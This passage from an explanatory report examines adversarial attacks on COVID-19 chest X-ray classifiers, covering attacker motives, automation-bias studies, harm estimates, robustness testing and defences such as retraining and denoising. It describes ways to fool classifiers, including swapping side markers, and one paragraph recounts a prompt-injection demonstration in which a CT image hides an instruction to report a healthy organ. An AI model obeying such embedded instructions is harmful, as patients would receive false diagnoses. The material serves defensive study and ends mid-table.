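Finlayson still thought the subject deserved attention, partly because the senior people he met at hospitals and insurers generally hadn't heard of adversarial examples, despite investing heavily in machine learning. He proposed that anyone evaluating a system should ask whether the people who supply the data and the people who develop or run the model want different results. If they do, the people running the model should be prepared for data crafted to produce the result the suppliers want. He accepted that many settings would have no such conflict.

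People usually had no reason to attack the COVID-19 tools. Staff at Bolton and SevenHills both supplied the X-rays and used the results. The doctors who sent pictures to XraySetu wanted to know what was wrong with their patients, and none of the published accounts mentions a payment that depended on the answer. In Mumbai, some patients may have wanted a different result from the city's, but the city's staff supplied the images.

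Other uses of the same software could have given people a reason to attack it. If an insurer had agreed to pay for COVID-19 treatment only when the software found signs of the disease, the hospital would have both supplied the X-ray and profited from a positive result. If an employer had let staff submit their own X-rays before returning to work, some of them would have had a reason to alter the images to get a negative result. Whether a tool attracts attackers therefore depends on what people use its results for, which can change even when the software stays the same.

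Finlayson also had a reason to study perturbations even if no one would use them to attack a model. Researchers can use them to measure a model's worst-case performance and to detect when it reacts to details that shouldn't matter. This supports testing the tools, but it doesn't show that anyone had a reason to attack them.

### Reported attacks up to October 2026

When the *Science* paper appeared in 2019, the researchers said that nobody had yet identified a cutting-edge adversarial attack in healthcare, according to Cosmos' *Researchers warn medical AI is vulnerable to attack*. As of October 2026, there still appears to be no publicly confirmed adversarial attack on an imaging model in clinical use. The people known to have fooled such models are researchers testing whether it could be done.

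However, *Incident Report* (2026), published on the website AI Security Wire, describes an attack on software that read chest X-rays at an NHS trust in the East of England. It says that someone deliberately manipulated images, causing the software to misclassify some X-rays over about six weeks, and that the trust confirmed the incident in May 2026. It is unclear who runs the site, and this report alone is not enough to treat the attack as real. If the trust or a regulator confirmed the account, that would be strong evidence that someone had both the access and a reason to attack this kind of tool.

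Behrends also describes a CT image containing a hidden instruction that told the AI system to ignore the disease and state that the organ looked healthy. This technique, called prompt injection, works on models that follow written instructions. The example was probably a demonstration rather than an attack on a hospital, because Behrends credits the article's CT illustration to a research paper.

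How much the lack of confirmed attacks proves depends on how likely someone would be to discover and report one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each attack had a 10% chance of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance of hearing nothing after $n$ attacks would be

$$0.9^n$$

On that assumption, the chance of seeing no reports would be about 35% after ten attacks and about 4% after 30. The lack of reports would therefore be good evidence against dozens of attacks but poor evidence against a handful.

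Some kinds of attack would also have been easier to discover than others. The non-targeted perturbation that made COVID-Net label nearly every X-ray as COVID-19 would have been obvious at a busy clinic, especially once PCR results came back negative. An attack that hid infections in a few patients would have been much harder to notice. Even without an attack, the Minnesota model missed infected people with mild symptoms, so a few more misses would have looked normal.

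Official records would not necessarily reveal an attack. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* uses public data on recalls, adverse events and known vulnerabilities to study threats to medical devices that use machine learning. But a hospital that mistook an attack for an ordinary error might report a wrong diagnosis, or nothing at all, and the record would not show that anyone had altered the image. To find out, investigators would need to compare the X-ray the software read with an untouched copy.

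The lack of reported attacks in 2020 and 2021 is even weaker evidence that attackers had no motive. Only a few COVID-19 tools were in use, and attackers had little time to learn about them, so they may have lacked the opportunity.

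## What false negatives and false positives do to patients and hospitals

A successful attack on the software does no harm if someone corrects the result in time. A doctor may look at the X-ray and disagree, or a later test may contradict the software. The argument's fifth premise is that the wrong result would get past these checks and hurt patients. The best evidence on how well the checks work comes from experiments in which researchers gave doctors altered images or wrong advice.

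### Whether radiologists notice altered images

An adversarial perturbation leaves the lungs looking the same, so a radiologist who reads the X-ray correctly will find that the software's answer doesn't fit, even without seeing the perturbation. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, expected experts to catch such attacks fairly easily for this reason. They therefore studied a harder case, in which the attacker changes the signs of disease in the image.

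Researchers built a breast cancer classifier using mammograms from 1,284 women, then trained GANs to add cancerous-looking tissue to normal images or remove it from images that showed cancer. The altered images fooled the classifier in 251 of the 363 test images it had originally classified correctly (69.1%). Removing cancerous tissue fooled it in 42 of 44 images, and adding cancerous-looking tissue fooled it in 209 of 319.

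Five breast radiologists then judged whether each of 436 images, half of them altered, was real or fake. Afterwards they studied 100 real images next to their altered versions and judged a new set of 440.

| Radiologist's experience | Fakes spotted before training | Real images recognised before training | Fakes spotted after training | Real images recognised after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
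| 14 years | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

The least experienced radiologist spotted 44% of the fakes but failed to recognise 39% of the real images, so she did little better than guessing. After the training, the radiologist with 13 years' experience spotted more fakes but recognised only about half of the real images. Only the radiologist with 12 years' experience clearly improved, and she still missed almost half of the fakes.

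RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports that radiologists also could not easily tell X-rays generated from scratch by a computer from real ones. According to AuntMinnie's *Can you spot a ‘deepfake’ x-ray?*, the study tested 17 radiologists from six countries, and one of its two image sets was made up of chest X-rays, half real and half generated.

These results are most relevant to attacks that swap the X-ray or paint over the disease, as Mirsky and colleagues did with CT scans. They don't show whether a doctor would overrule a classifier that has misread a genuine-looking X-ray, because Zhou and colleagues did not ask for a diagnosis.

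### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) measured how often doctors accept wrong advice about chest X-rays. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them.

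Each doctor reviewed eight cases online. Each case included an X-ray, a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the doctors believed it came from an AI system called CHEST-AI and the rest believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected both pieces of wrong advice | 28% | 17% |
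| Accepted both | 28% | 42% |

The remaining doctors must have rejected one piece of wrong advice and accepted the other. So the radiologists rejected about 50% of the wrong advice overall, and the other doctors about 38%.

The radiologists rated the advice as lower quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as often. A hospital therefore can't assume that doctors who say they distrust the software will reject its wrong advice.

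The scoring probably overstated the doctors' accuracy, because Gaube and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the doctor rejected a wrong diagnosis, whatever the doctor suggested instead. The experiment also had no group that worked without advice, so it can't show how many of the errors the advice caused. Some of the X-rays were hard to read because the disease was behind the heart or at the top of the lung, where doctors often miss it.

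Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, included readings without AI advice. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a CT scan for possible lung cancer. Half the patients had cancer. The radiologists worked alone in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that the researchers had made up and presented as coming from AI programs. These results were wrong for 12 patients, with four cancers marked normal and eight healthy patients marked abnormal, and right for the other 78.

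One radiologist partly saw through the deception, so the analysis covers the other five. The table shows how often those five made the wrong decision on the 12 X-rays with wrong results.

| Session | Cancers missed | Healthy patients sent for CT |
|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result, kept on record | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result, deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result, kept on record, with a box around anything suspicious | 20.7% | 80.5% |

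The figures for missed cancers are rough because they come from only 20 readings per session; the 95% confidence interval for the 33.0% runs from 21.5% to 46.9%. But the experiment is a good model of an attack, because the disease was visible and the radiologists almost never missed these four cancers when they worked alone. When the software classified the images as normal, the radiologists followed it in between a fifth and a third of readings.

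The radiologists agreed with the AI's false alarms slightly more often when they believed the hospital would keep its answers on record. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists may feel it is legally risky to disagree with software on record.

### The same effect in mammography

Radiologists were even more easily misled in an experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). They assigned each mammogram to one of the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions from a supposed AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

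| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Choosing among several categories is harder than deciding between healthy and ill, and a rating one category too high would not always change the patient's care. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the percentages directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

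AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study, published in July 2026, that tested how a commercial AI product's real mistakes affected readers. Ten readers assessed 60 mammograms without the software and again with it six weeks later. For the cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without it to 39% with it.

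For healthy women whose mammograms the software had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The researchers took this as a sign that people can dismiss false alarms more easily than find a disease the software has missed. But the readers could have produced the same figures by becoming more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. Bernstein and colleagues found that false alarms misled radiologists too.

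It's unclear how well experience protects a reader. It helped in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. But Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks and found that neither years of experience nor specialising in the chest predicted whether AI helped or harmed their performance, which depended instead on whether the AI was right.

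### Why some studies find less harm

Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted an X-ray before seeing the AI's answer. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points.

The order may explain much of the difference, though the experiments also differed in their tasks and participants. Someone who has already reached a diagnosis has a reason to question a different answer from the computer, while someone who sees the computer's answer first may look mainly for signs that support it. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually ask a colleague for advice after looking at the case themselves, and suggest that showing AI advice only on request might reduce overreliance.

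*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung disease from tissue with AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. The pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of these, but in 81 of the 93 they had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, they had been right without it. Across the trial, 477 readings went from wrong to right with AI assistance.

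The AI and the pathologists may have made mistakes on the same difficult cases. If so, most of the AI's mistakes did little extra damage, because the pathologist would have been wrong anyway. An adversarial attack can do more harm, because the attacker can make the software fail on an easy case that the pathologist would have diagnosed correctly.

The trial gives a rough idea of what might happen then. The pathologists could have been right without the AI in at most 39 of the 120 readings: the 12 in which they changed to its wrong answer and the 27 in which they didn't end up agreeing with it. The AI therefore misled them in at least 31% (12 of 39) of the readings they would otherwise have got right. That is close to the share of obvious cancers that the radiologists missed in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, although the tasks were very different.

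Five radiology societies note in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* that recent studies cast doubt on the idea that a human and an AI will reliably catch each other's mistakes.

### What carries over to COVID-19 X-rays

None of these experiments tested whether doctors would notice an attack on COVID-19 software. The chest X-ray studies come closest, but they involved lung cancer, which often appears as a single lump, while COVID-19 can cause faint, cloudy patches in both lungs. Influenza and other infections can cause similar patches, so a doctor has less reason to be sure that the software is wrong.

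To cause a false negative, an attacker has to change the result for a patient the software would otherwise have flagged. Such a patient usually has visible signs of disease, which a radiologist has a good chance of seeing. If the X-ray looks normal, the software will often miss the infection even without an attack.

False positives are harder to refute by looking at the X-ray. When the software reports COVID-19 on an X-ray that looks healthy to the doctor, the patient may be uninfected, but many infected people have normal X-rays, as the study in Lesotho and South Africa found. The doctor might also believe that the software has found something too subtle for a person to see.

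How each hospital used its tool also matters. A radiologist at Bolton who used qXR as a second reader could form an opinion first, as the participants did in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. At SevenHills, the radiologist started from a draft the software had written, which is closer to the experiments that found larger effects. The doctors in Mumbai's fever clinics and those who used XraySetu most resembled the internal and emergency medicine doctors in Gaube and colleagues' study, who accepted about 62% of the wrong advice. Unlike the doctors in that online experiment, though, they could examine and question the patient.

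XraySetu's heatmap might not have helped much. In a study by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists missed fewer cancers on X-rays that the software had wrongly called normal when it drew boxes around suspicious areas on other X-rays. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists time and attention, which they could then give to the X-rays without boxes. That benefits someone who knows how to search an X-ray, and many of XraySetu's users had no radiologist to do this.

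### An infected patient reported as clear

If the doctor doesn't catch a false negative, the harm depends on where the patient goes next. A patient with mild symptoms may go home, stop isolating and infect other people. In 2020 there was little specific treatment for mild COVID-19, so the immediate danger was often greater for the patient's family than for the patient. The patient may also wait longer to come back if the illness gets worse.

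Doctors would probably admit a sicker patient whatever the software reported. They can also measure a low oxygen level and give oxygen without knowing the cause. The diagnosis matters more for other treatments, such as dexamethasone, a steroid that became standard from mid-2020 for COVID-19 patients who needed oxygen. A false negative could delay that treatment until a PCR result or a change in symptoms made the doctor reconsider.

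The patient might meanwhile get a bed among uninfected people. In many countries, patients and staff infected one another in hospital outbreaks of COVID-19, often before anyone had recognised the first case. Staff who believed a patient was uninfected might also wear less protective equipment or skip precautions such as leaving the X-ray room empty for a time afterwards.

The delay could be short where PCR was available, but even at the Oxford hospital the PCR result typically came about 20 hours after the X-ray report, long enough for a patient to spend a night in a shared bay. In the Indian cities where PCR results took more than a week, the software's mistake could have gone uncorrected for most of the patient's infectious period.

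This evidence about spread comes from ordinary failures, such as the test shortages Rubin and colleagues described, infections without symptoms, swabs taken too early and results that arrived late. An attack that caused a false negative could have the same consequences, but no one is known to have caused a hospital outbreak by perturbing an X-ray.

By late 2020, many hospitals had staff wear masks with all patients, and some tested everyone at admission. A false negative from the software would have mattered less in those hospitals than in one that used the result to decide which patients needed precautions.

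### An uninfected patient reported as infected

The most direct danger of a false positive is that the patient catches the virus in hospital. If staff put flagged patients together on a COVID-19 ward, someone who arrived with heart failure or bacterial pneumonia could spend days next to people who have COVID-19. A single room would prevent this, but hospitals had few to spare during surges.

The wrong diagnosis could also delay treatment of the real illness. Fluid from a failing heart can cloud the lungs on an X-ray, but it needs different treatment from a virus. The patient may wait longer for a scan or an operation because of the precautions, or because a surgeon prefers to postpone. The non-targeted attacks made COVID-Net label nearly all the X-rays of patients with other kinds of pneumonia as COVID-19, so these patients would have been among those affected.

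False positives from chest X-ray software are already a concern in ordinary care. In *Navigating the Spectrum*, the software alone reported 1.7 times as many positive findings as radiologists did when using it. The researchers point out that a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary CT scan and psychological stress. In the worst case, a doctor might put a tube into the chest of someone who doesn't have a collapsed lung. These examples did not involve COVID-19 or an attacker, but the radiologists' corrections show that a human check can remove many of the software's false alarms. The radiologists had the advantage of a side view of the chest, which the software did not use.

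A false positive also affects other patients. A wrongly isolated patient occupies a bed that an infected person may need, and staff spend time changing protective equipment. If the software wrongly flags a nurse or doctor, that person may be unable to work until another test comes back. One such error hardly matters to a large hospital, but hundreds in a day could require more isolation beds than it has.

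### An illustrative example with 1,000 patients

The following calculation shows how the two kinds of attack would change the number of errors at an imaginary clinic. Suppose that 100 of its 1,000 patients are infected and that the software has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, which is better than the deployed tools achieved in the studies described earlier.

The success rates for the attacks in the table come from Hirano and colleagues, who made the Small version of COVID-Net classify 96% of images as "normal" in one attack and 100% as "COVID-19" in another.

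| | Infected, flagged | Infected, missed | Uninfected, wrongly flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90 | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| 96% forced to "normal" | 4 | 96 | 36 | 40 |
| All forced to "COVID-19" | 100 | 0 | 900 | 1,000 |

Even without an attack, half of the 180 flagged patients are uninfected, so a clinic that sent them all to a COVID-19 ward would expose 90 uninfected people to the virus.

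An attack that makes the software label images "normal" raises the number of missed infections from 10 to 96, assuming it works equally well on infected and uninfected patients. If all 40 images on which the attack failed came from infected patients, the software would miss 60 infections instead.

Doctors would correct some of these mistakes. If they rejected wrong results as often as the internal and emergency medicine doctors in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, about 60 of the 96 missed patients would still leave with the wrong diagnosis. That estimate is crude, because doctors would soon stop trusting software that labelled one ill patient after another as normal.

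### Attacks on everyone and attacks on one patient

The clinic could notice either of these attacks by counting how many patients the software flags each day. Without an attack, it would expect 180, and chance alone would typically move the number by about

$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.18 \times 0.82} \approx 12$$

A count of 40 or 1,000 is far outside that range. The number of infected patients also changes during an epidemic, but this could not explain either count. If a share $p$ of the patients is infected, the software should flag a share of

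$$0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$$

The share of X-rays the software reads as positive is 10% when nobody is infected and 90% when everybody is. The attacks produce shares of 4% and 100%, which no level of infection could plausibly explain if the software is working normally. These limits would differ for a real tool, and to set them the clinic would have to know the tool's sensitivity and specificity on local patients.

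A small clinic would need longer to collect enough results to notice the attack. Among 50 patients, it would expect to flag nine, but the attack that forces "normal" would reduce that to about two. With no attack and the usual share of infected patients, a count of two or fewer would occur in about one in 290 batches of 50. After those 50 patients, the attack would have caused the clinic to miss about four more infected patients than usual. If the clinic with 1,000 patients checked its count only at the end of the day, it would have missed 86 more than usual.

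Counting positive results would not reveal an attack on one patient. If the attacker hid an infection the software would have caught, the count would fall from 180 to 179, and the patient's false negative would look like the ten the software produces anyway.

An attacker could also take a middle course and hide 20 of the 90 infected patients whom the software would have flagged. That would triple the number of missed infections, from 10 to 30, but still leave 160 patients flagged, which would not be an unusually low count. If the attack continued for weeks, the missing positives would add up, but the clinic might mistake them for a real fall in infections.

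Large attacks therefore succeed only if the clinic doesn't count its results or reacts too slowly. Smaller attacks can go unnoticed in the counts, but the attacker has to choose patients and alter only their images. A universal perturbation makes it easy to attack everyone, but using it on only a few infected people requires knowing or guessing who is infected before the software reads the X-ray.

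### What a PCR test for everyone would change

Suppose the clinic also gives everyone a PCR test. *The role of chest imaging in the diagnosis, management, and monitoring* estimates that PCR misses 38% of infections on the day symptoms begin and 20% three days later. The number of patients the clinic misses then depends on what it does when the two tests disagree.

If a hospital treats patients as infected when either test is positive, it misses only the infected patients whom both tests miss. The table assumes that the two tests' errors are independent.

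| Infected people missed, out of 100 | PCR misses 20% | PCR misses 38% |
|---|---|---|
| Software without an attack, plus PCR | 2 | 4 |
| Software with 96% forced to "normal", plus PCR | 19 | 36 |
| PCR alone | 20 | 38 |

Under attack, the software adds almost nothing to PCR, but the clinic does no worse than it would without it. The harm comes from losing a benefit that doctors had started to rely on. The first row is probably too optimistic, because people early in their illness are more likely to have both a false-negative PCR and a normal X-ray.

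The relative change is larger for a single targeted patient. With the better PCR figure, the chance that both tests miss the infection rises from 2% to 20%. An attacker trying to hide that infection would still fail four times out of five, unless the clinic acted on the X-ray before the PCR result came back.

The clinic could instead let the PCR result overrule the software. The number of missed infections would then be 20 or 38 with or without an attack, and the software would affect only what happened while the patient waited. This rule also protects uninfected people better. If an attacker made the software label every image "COVID-19", the 900 false positives would last only until the PCR results arrived, whereas they would all remain if either positive result counted.

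Comparing the two tests would also help the clinic notice an attack, though a single mismatch would still look like an ordinary error. If PCR misses 20% of infections and an attack forces 96% of images to "normal", the software would clear about 77 people with positive PCR results instead of the usual eight.

But a clinic that could test everyone had less need for X-ray software. Suppose the imaginary clinic has only 200 PCR kits for its 1,000 patients, which is more realistic for Mumbai in spring 2020, and uses the software to decide who gets one. Without an attack, the clinic first tests the 180 patients the software flags. They include 90 of the infected patients, and if PCR misses 20% of infections, it detects 72 of those 90.

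If the attack makes the software label every image "COVID-19", the software no longer helps the clinic choose whom to test. If the clinic tested 200 people at random, about 20 would be infected, and PCR would find about 16 of them. An attack that hides infections has the same effect. It leaves 40 people flagged, four of them infected, and the clinic could use the other 160 kits on people the software cleared, about 16 of whom would be infected. PCR would again find about 16 of the 20. When tests are this scarce, an attack that only causes false alarms can leave as many infected people undiagnosed as one designed to hide them.

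## How robustness can be tested and improved before use

In 2020, a developer needed to test a COVID-19 classifier on ordinary X-rays from new hospitals and on deliberately altered X-rays to know whether it was safe for patients. Most published classifiers had not passed the first test.

### Validation without an attacker

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for papers from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that described new models for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 papers, of which 61 remained after they removed duplicates, irrelevant papers and papers with inadequately documented methods. They judged none of the models in these 61 papers to be of potential clinical use.

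The reviewers read 254 deep-learning papers in full, and 215 failed the check on documentation. Of those, 132 did not properly explain how the researchers had chosen their final model. Of the 37 deep-learning papers that passed, 29 had no external validation and 30 had no robustness or sensitivity analysis, which does not have to involve an attacker. One team reported external validation on a collection that already contained the team's training images.

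The training data were often a problem too. About half of the 61 papers used public collections, and anyone could add images to some of these, so the researchers could not be sure that the patients had COVID-19. Several teams used children's X-rays as the uninfected examples, so a model could score well by telling children from adults.

The review assessed papers, so it would not cover a company that had published nothing about its model, and it doesn't settle whether a particular commercial product was fit for use. The best-performing types of network for X-rays had reported accuracies of 88% to 99%, but the review shows that high published accuracy was poor evidence that a model was fit for use.

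### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated how much COVID-19 classifiers depended on shortcuts. They first assembled a dataset the way other researchers had. Their 408 COVID-19 images came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the way the patients stood, would therefore predict the diagnosis perfectly.

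DeGrave and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on these images, and it lost half of its predictive performance when they tested it on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. They then trained a network on the Spanish X-rays, where images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region, and it also did badly on the other collection. Simpler networks did no better. The gap remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so mild cases with normal X-rays could not explain it.

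To find out what the network was using, researchers mapped the pixels that most influenced its answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the edges of the image or the letter that radiographers add to mark the patient's left or right side. The style of this letter differed between the sources.

DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the letters between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. The network's estimate of the odds that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose about a millionfold, enough to raise a probability from 0.1% to 99.9%. For the infected patient, the odds fell by a factor of about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

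Anyone who knew about this shortcut could have attacked the network with an image editor, without computing a gradient. The change would have been visible, but a radiologist would have had little reason to suspect a different letter.

COVID-Net's training data, COVIDx, also had shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that images with and without COVID-19 differed in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This may help explain why COVID-Net classified more images as COVID-19 when Hirano and colleagues added random noise, since noise changes how sharp an image appears. Nobody seems to have tested that explanation directly.

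External validation catches many shortcuts, but not those that also work at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could use images from other hospitals to recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, for example, a model could become more accurate at both by recognising men. Developers therefore also need to examine what the model responds to, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters.

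Collecting more images doesn't necessarily help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*. The paper describes free software that checks large collections for quality problems before training.

### Why ordinary accuracy does not measure robustness

Developers usually test a model on images they set aside before training. These come from the same sources as the training images and contain the same shortcuts, so a model that depends on shortcuts will still do well. External validation uses images from other sources, but neither test normally includes altered images.

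Robust accuracy measures something else. For a size limit $\xi$, it is the share of images on which the model $C$ gives the correct answer $y$ whatever perturbation the attacker chooses:

$$\Pr\left[\,C(x+\rho)=y \ \text{ for every } \rho \text{ with } \|\rho\|\le\xi\,\right]$$

An image counts as a failure if a single perturbation $\rho$ makes the model misread it, even if millions of others have no effect. A model such as VGG16 can therefore read almost every ordinary X-ray correctly and still fail on most perturbed ones.

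Researchers can't try every possible perturbation, so they run an attack and count how many images the model still classifies correctly. A better attack might have fooled the model on some of those images. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and it will be too high if the attack is weak.

### What a robustness test has to specify

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers. Five of the papers concerned COVID-19, including those by Hirano, Pal and Rahman and their colleagues. Ghamizi and colleagues then tested seven models that covered 18 diseases.

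They recommend starting with a precise and realistic threat model. Only five of the 16 papers considered an attacker with less than full access to the model. Four of the five COVID-19 papers tested only white-box attacks, which assume full access. Such tests help find the worst case but don't show what an outsider could do to a hospital's private software. A test of XraySetu, for example, could have assumed an attacker who can send in any picture and read the report but doesn't have the model's parameters. For software connected to a PACS, the test should also include an employee who can alter stored images.

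The test also needs a range of perturbation sizes and an attack strong enough to use them. Fourteen of the papers used potentially strong methods such as PGD, but with few steps and small size limits. Some simple checks can expose a weak attack:

- Adding more steps should eventually stop lowering the accuracy.
- A larger size limit should never raise the accuracy, because it still allows all the smaller perturbations.
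- An attack computed on the model itself should do at least as much damage as one transferred from another model.
- Random noise of the same size should do much less damage.

Another warning sign is accuracy that levels off well above zero as the size limit grows, because an attacker with no limit could turn any X-ray into a different one. Inception-v3's accuracy levelled off at 56% in Pal, Gupta and colleagues' experiment, though they did not try very large perturbations. Hirano and colleagues included the random noise but restricted the attacker to one pattern for all patients. At the 1% limit, their attack left almost all COVID-19 images correctly labelled. A separate perturbation for each image could have been more effective, so this result is weak evidence that infected patients were safe from small changes.

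Each of the 16 papers used a single collection of chest X-rays. To see whether this mattered, Ghamizi and colleagues attacked several DenseNet-121 models with PGD, changing each pixel by at most one grey level. The table shows the share of X-rays for which the model's top-ranked disease was still correct.

| Model's training images | Tested on NIH images | Tested on CheXpert images | Tested on PadChest images |
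|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.8% | 34.4% | 3.3% |
| CheXpert | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| PadChest | 8.3% | 11.8% | 12.1% |
| All three | 4.8% | 5.6% | 8.6% |

The NIH model appears ten times as robust on CheXpert images as on PadChest images. But the results tables don't give the same measure without an attack, so ordinary mistakes may account for some of the differences. Two of the checks also fail. Perturbations computed on other models did slightly more damage to the CheXpert model than those computed on the model itself, and in another test accuracy rose from 3.8% to 8.1% as the limit on perturbation size increased. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that their 25 steps were too few for the larger limits. Their advice to use several collections is sound, but these percentages may not reliably measure how robust each model was.

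The number of infected patients in the test matters too. If an attack fails on all $n$ images, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$. Getting that upper limit down to 1% would take about 300 COVID-19 images, roughly ten times as many as Hirano and colleagues had.

### Weighing errors by the harm they do

Ghamizi and colleagues argue that a test should also count some errors as worse than others. They designed an attack that pushes the model towards diseases that rarely occur with the one it first reported. The NIH model's accuracy fell to 2.7% under this attack, compared with 13.8% under the ordinary one.

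How rarely two diseases occur together is only a rough guide to harm, because they may need the same treatment. For COVID-19, it makes more sense to weigh missed infections against false alarms. In the imaginary clinic with 1,000 patients, the attack that forced "normal" caused 96 missed infections and 36 false alarms, while the attack that forced "COVID-19" caused 900 false alarms. If missing an infected patient is $c$ times as bad as wrongly flagging an uninfected one, the two attacks do equal harm when

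$$96c + 36 = 900$$

which gives $c = 9$. A clinic that considers a missed infection more than nine times as bad should worry more about the attack that hides infections, although it causes far fewer errors. The right value of $c$ depends on what the clinic does next, including whether it puts flagged patients together on one ward.

### Adversarial retraining

Developers who find that a model is fragile can train it further on perturbed images with the correct labels. Hirano and colleagues did this with the Small version of COVID-Net. They computed ten universal perturbations, added a randomly chosen one to each image in half of the training set, and trained the model for five more passes through the data. Then they computed a new perturbation against the retrained model and measured how well it worked. They repeated the procedure five times.

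At the 2% limit, retraining reduced the fooling rate from 87.4% to 22.1%. Under attack, the retrained model read almost all the normal and COVID-19 images correctly, but still misread 45% of the pneumonia images. Hirano and colleagues created new perturbations against the retrained model each time, which made the test fairer than reusing the old ones.

Hirano and colleagues also retrained the model against perturbations designed to make it answer "COVID-19", at the 1% limit. After five rounds, the model put 16.5% of the test images (38 images) in that class, down from 84.0%. Fifteen of the 38 were pneumonia images, which leaves at most 23 of the 31 COVID-19 images. If these figures are right, the model missed at least eight infected patients, although the researchers report that it read almost all the COVID-19 images correctly. Retraining the model against false alarms may have caused it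 to miss real cases.

Hirano and colleagues did not report any retraining against the attack that makes infected patients look healthy, which is the more dangerous attack where nobody would catch the error. They also tested the retrained model only against universal perturbations, but an attacker could compute a perturbation for a particular patient instead. Retraining took a lot of computation, and they warn that other researchers have already found ways around it.

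### Denoising

A denoiser is a second network that tries to remove the perturbation before the classifier reads the image. *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier* describes one trained to protect a VGG-19 network. The denoiser was first trained to make the cleaned image match the original pixel by pixel, but this had no effect because the perturbations were so small that the differences barely registered. It was then trained to make the classifier's scores for the cleaned image match its scores for the original.

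Under attack, VGG-19's accuracy was 8% without the denoiser and 82% with the denoiser's second version. But on images with perturbations transferred from VGG-19, COVID-Net's accuracy fell from 64% without the denoiser to 33% with it. A hospital therefore can't assume that putting the denoiser in front of a classifier it already owns, without retraining the classifier, will protect it.

The detailed results are worse than that figure suggests. They match what COVID-Net would have scored by labelling every X-ray as normal, on a test set with equal numbers in each of the three classes. The filter meant to protect patients therefore seems to have made COVID-Net miss every infection.

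The researchers call the VGG-19 experiment "white box" because they trained the denoiser with the same classifier it protected, but they computed the perturbations on the classifier alone. An attacker who knew about the denoiser would compute the gradient through both networks, and the experiment doesn't show how well the defence would withstand that attack.

### Rounding the grey levels

Tripathi and Mishra (2020), in *Fuzzy Unique Image Transformation*, proposed reducing the number of grey levels in the image before the classifier reads it. In their example, each new level replaces about 20 old ones. A pixel value of 78 becomes level 4, and if an attacker raises it to 81, it still becomes level 4, so the change disappears.

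The method was tested on 1,125 X-rays, 125 of them from patients with COVID-19. The table shows the accuracy of a three-class ResNet-18. Plain rounding divides the brightness into equal steps of 32 grey levels. The basic iterative method is closely related to projected gradient descent (PGD).

| Attack | Largest change, in grey levels | No defence | Tripathi and Mishra's method | Plain rounding |
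|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88.1% | 87.3% | 86.9% |
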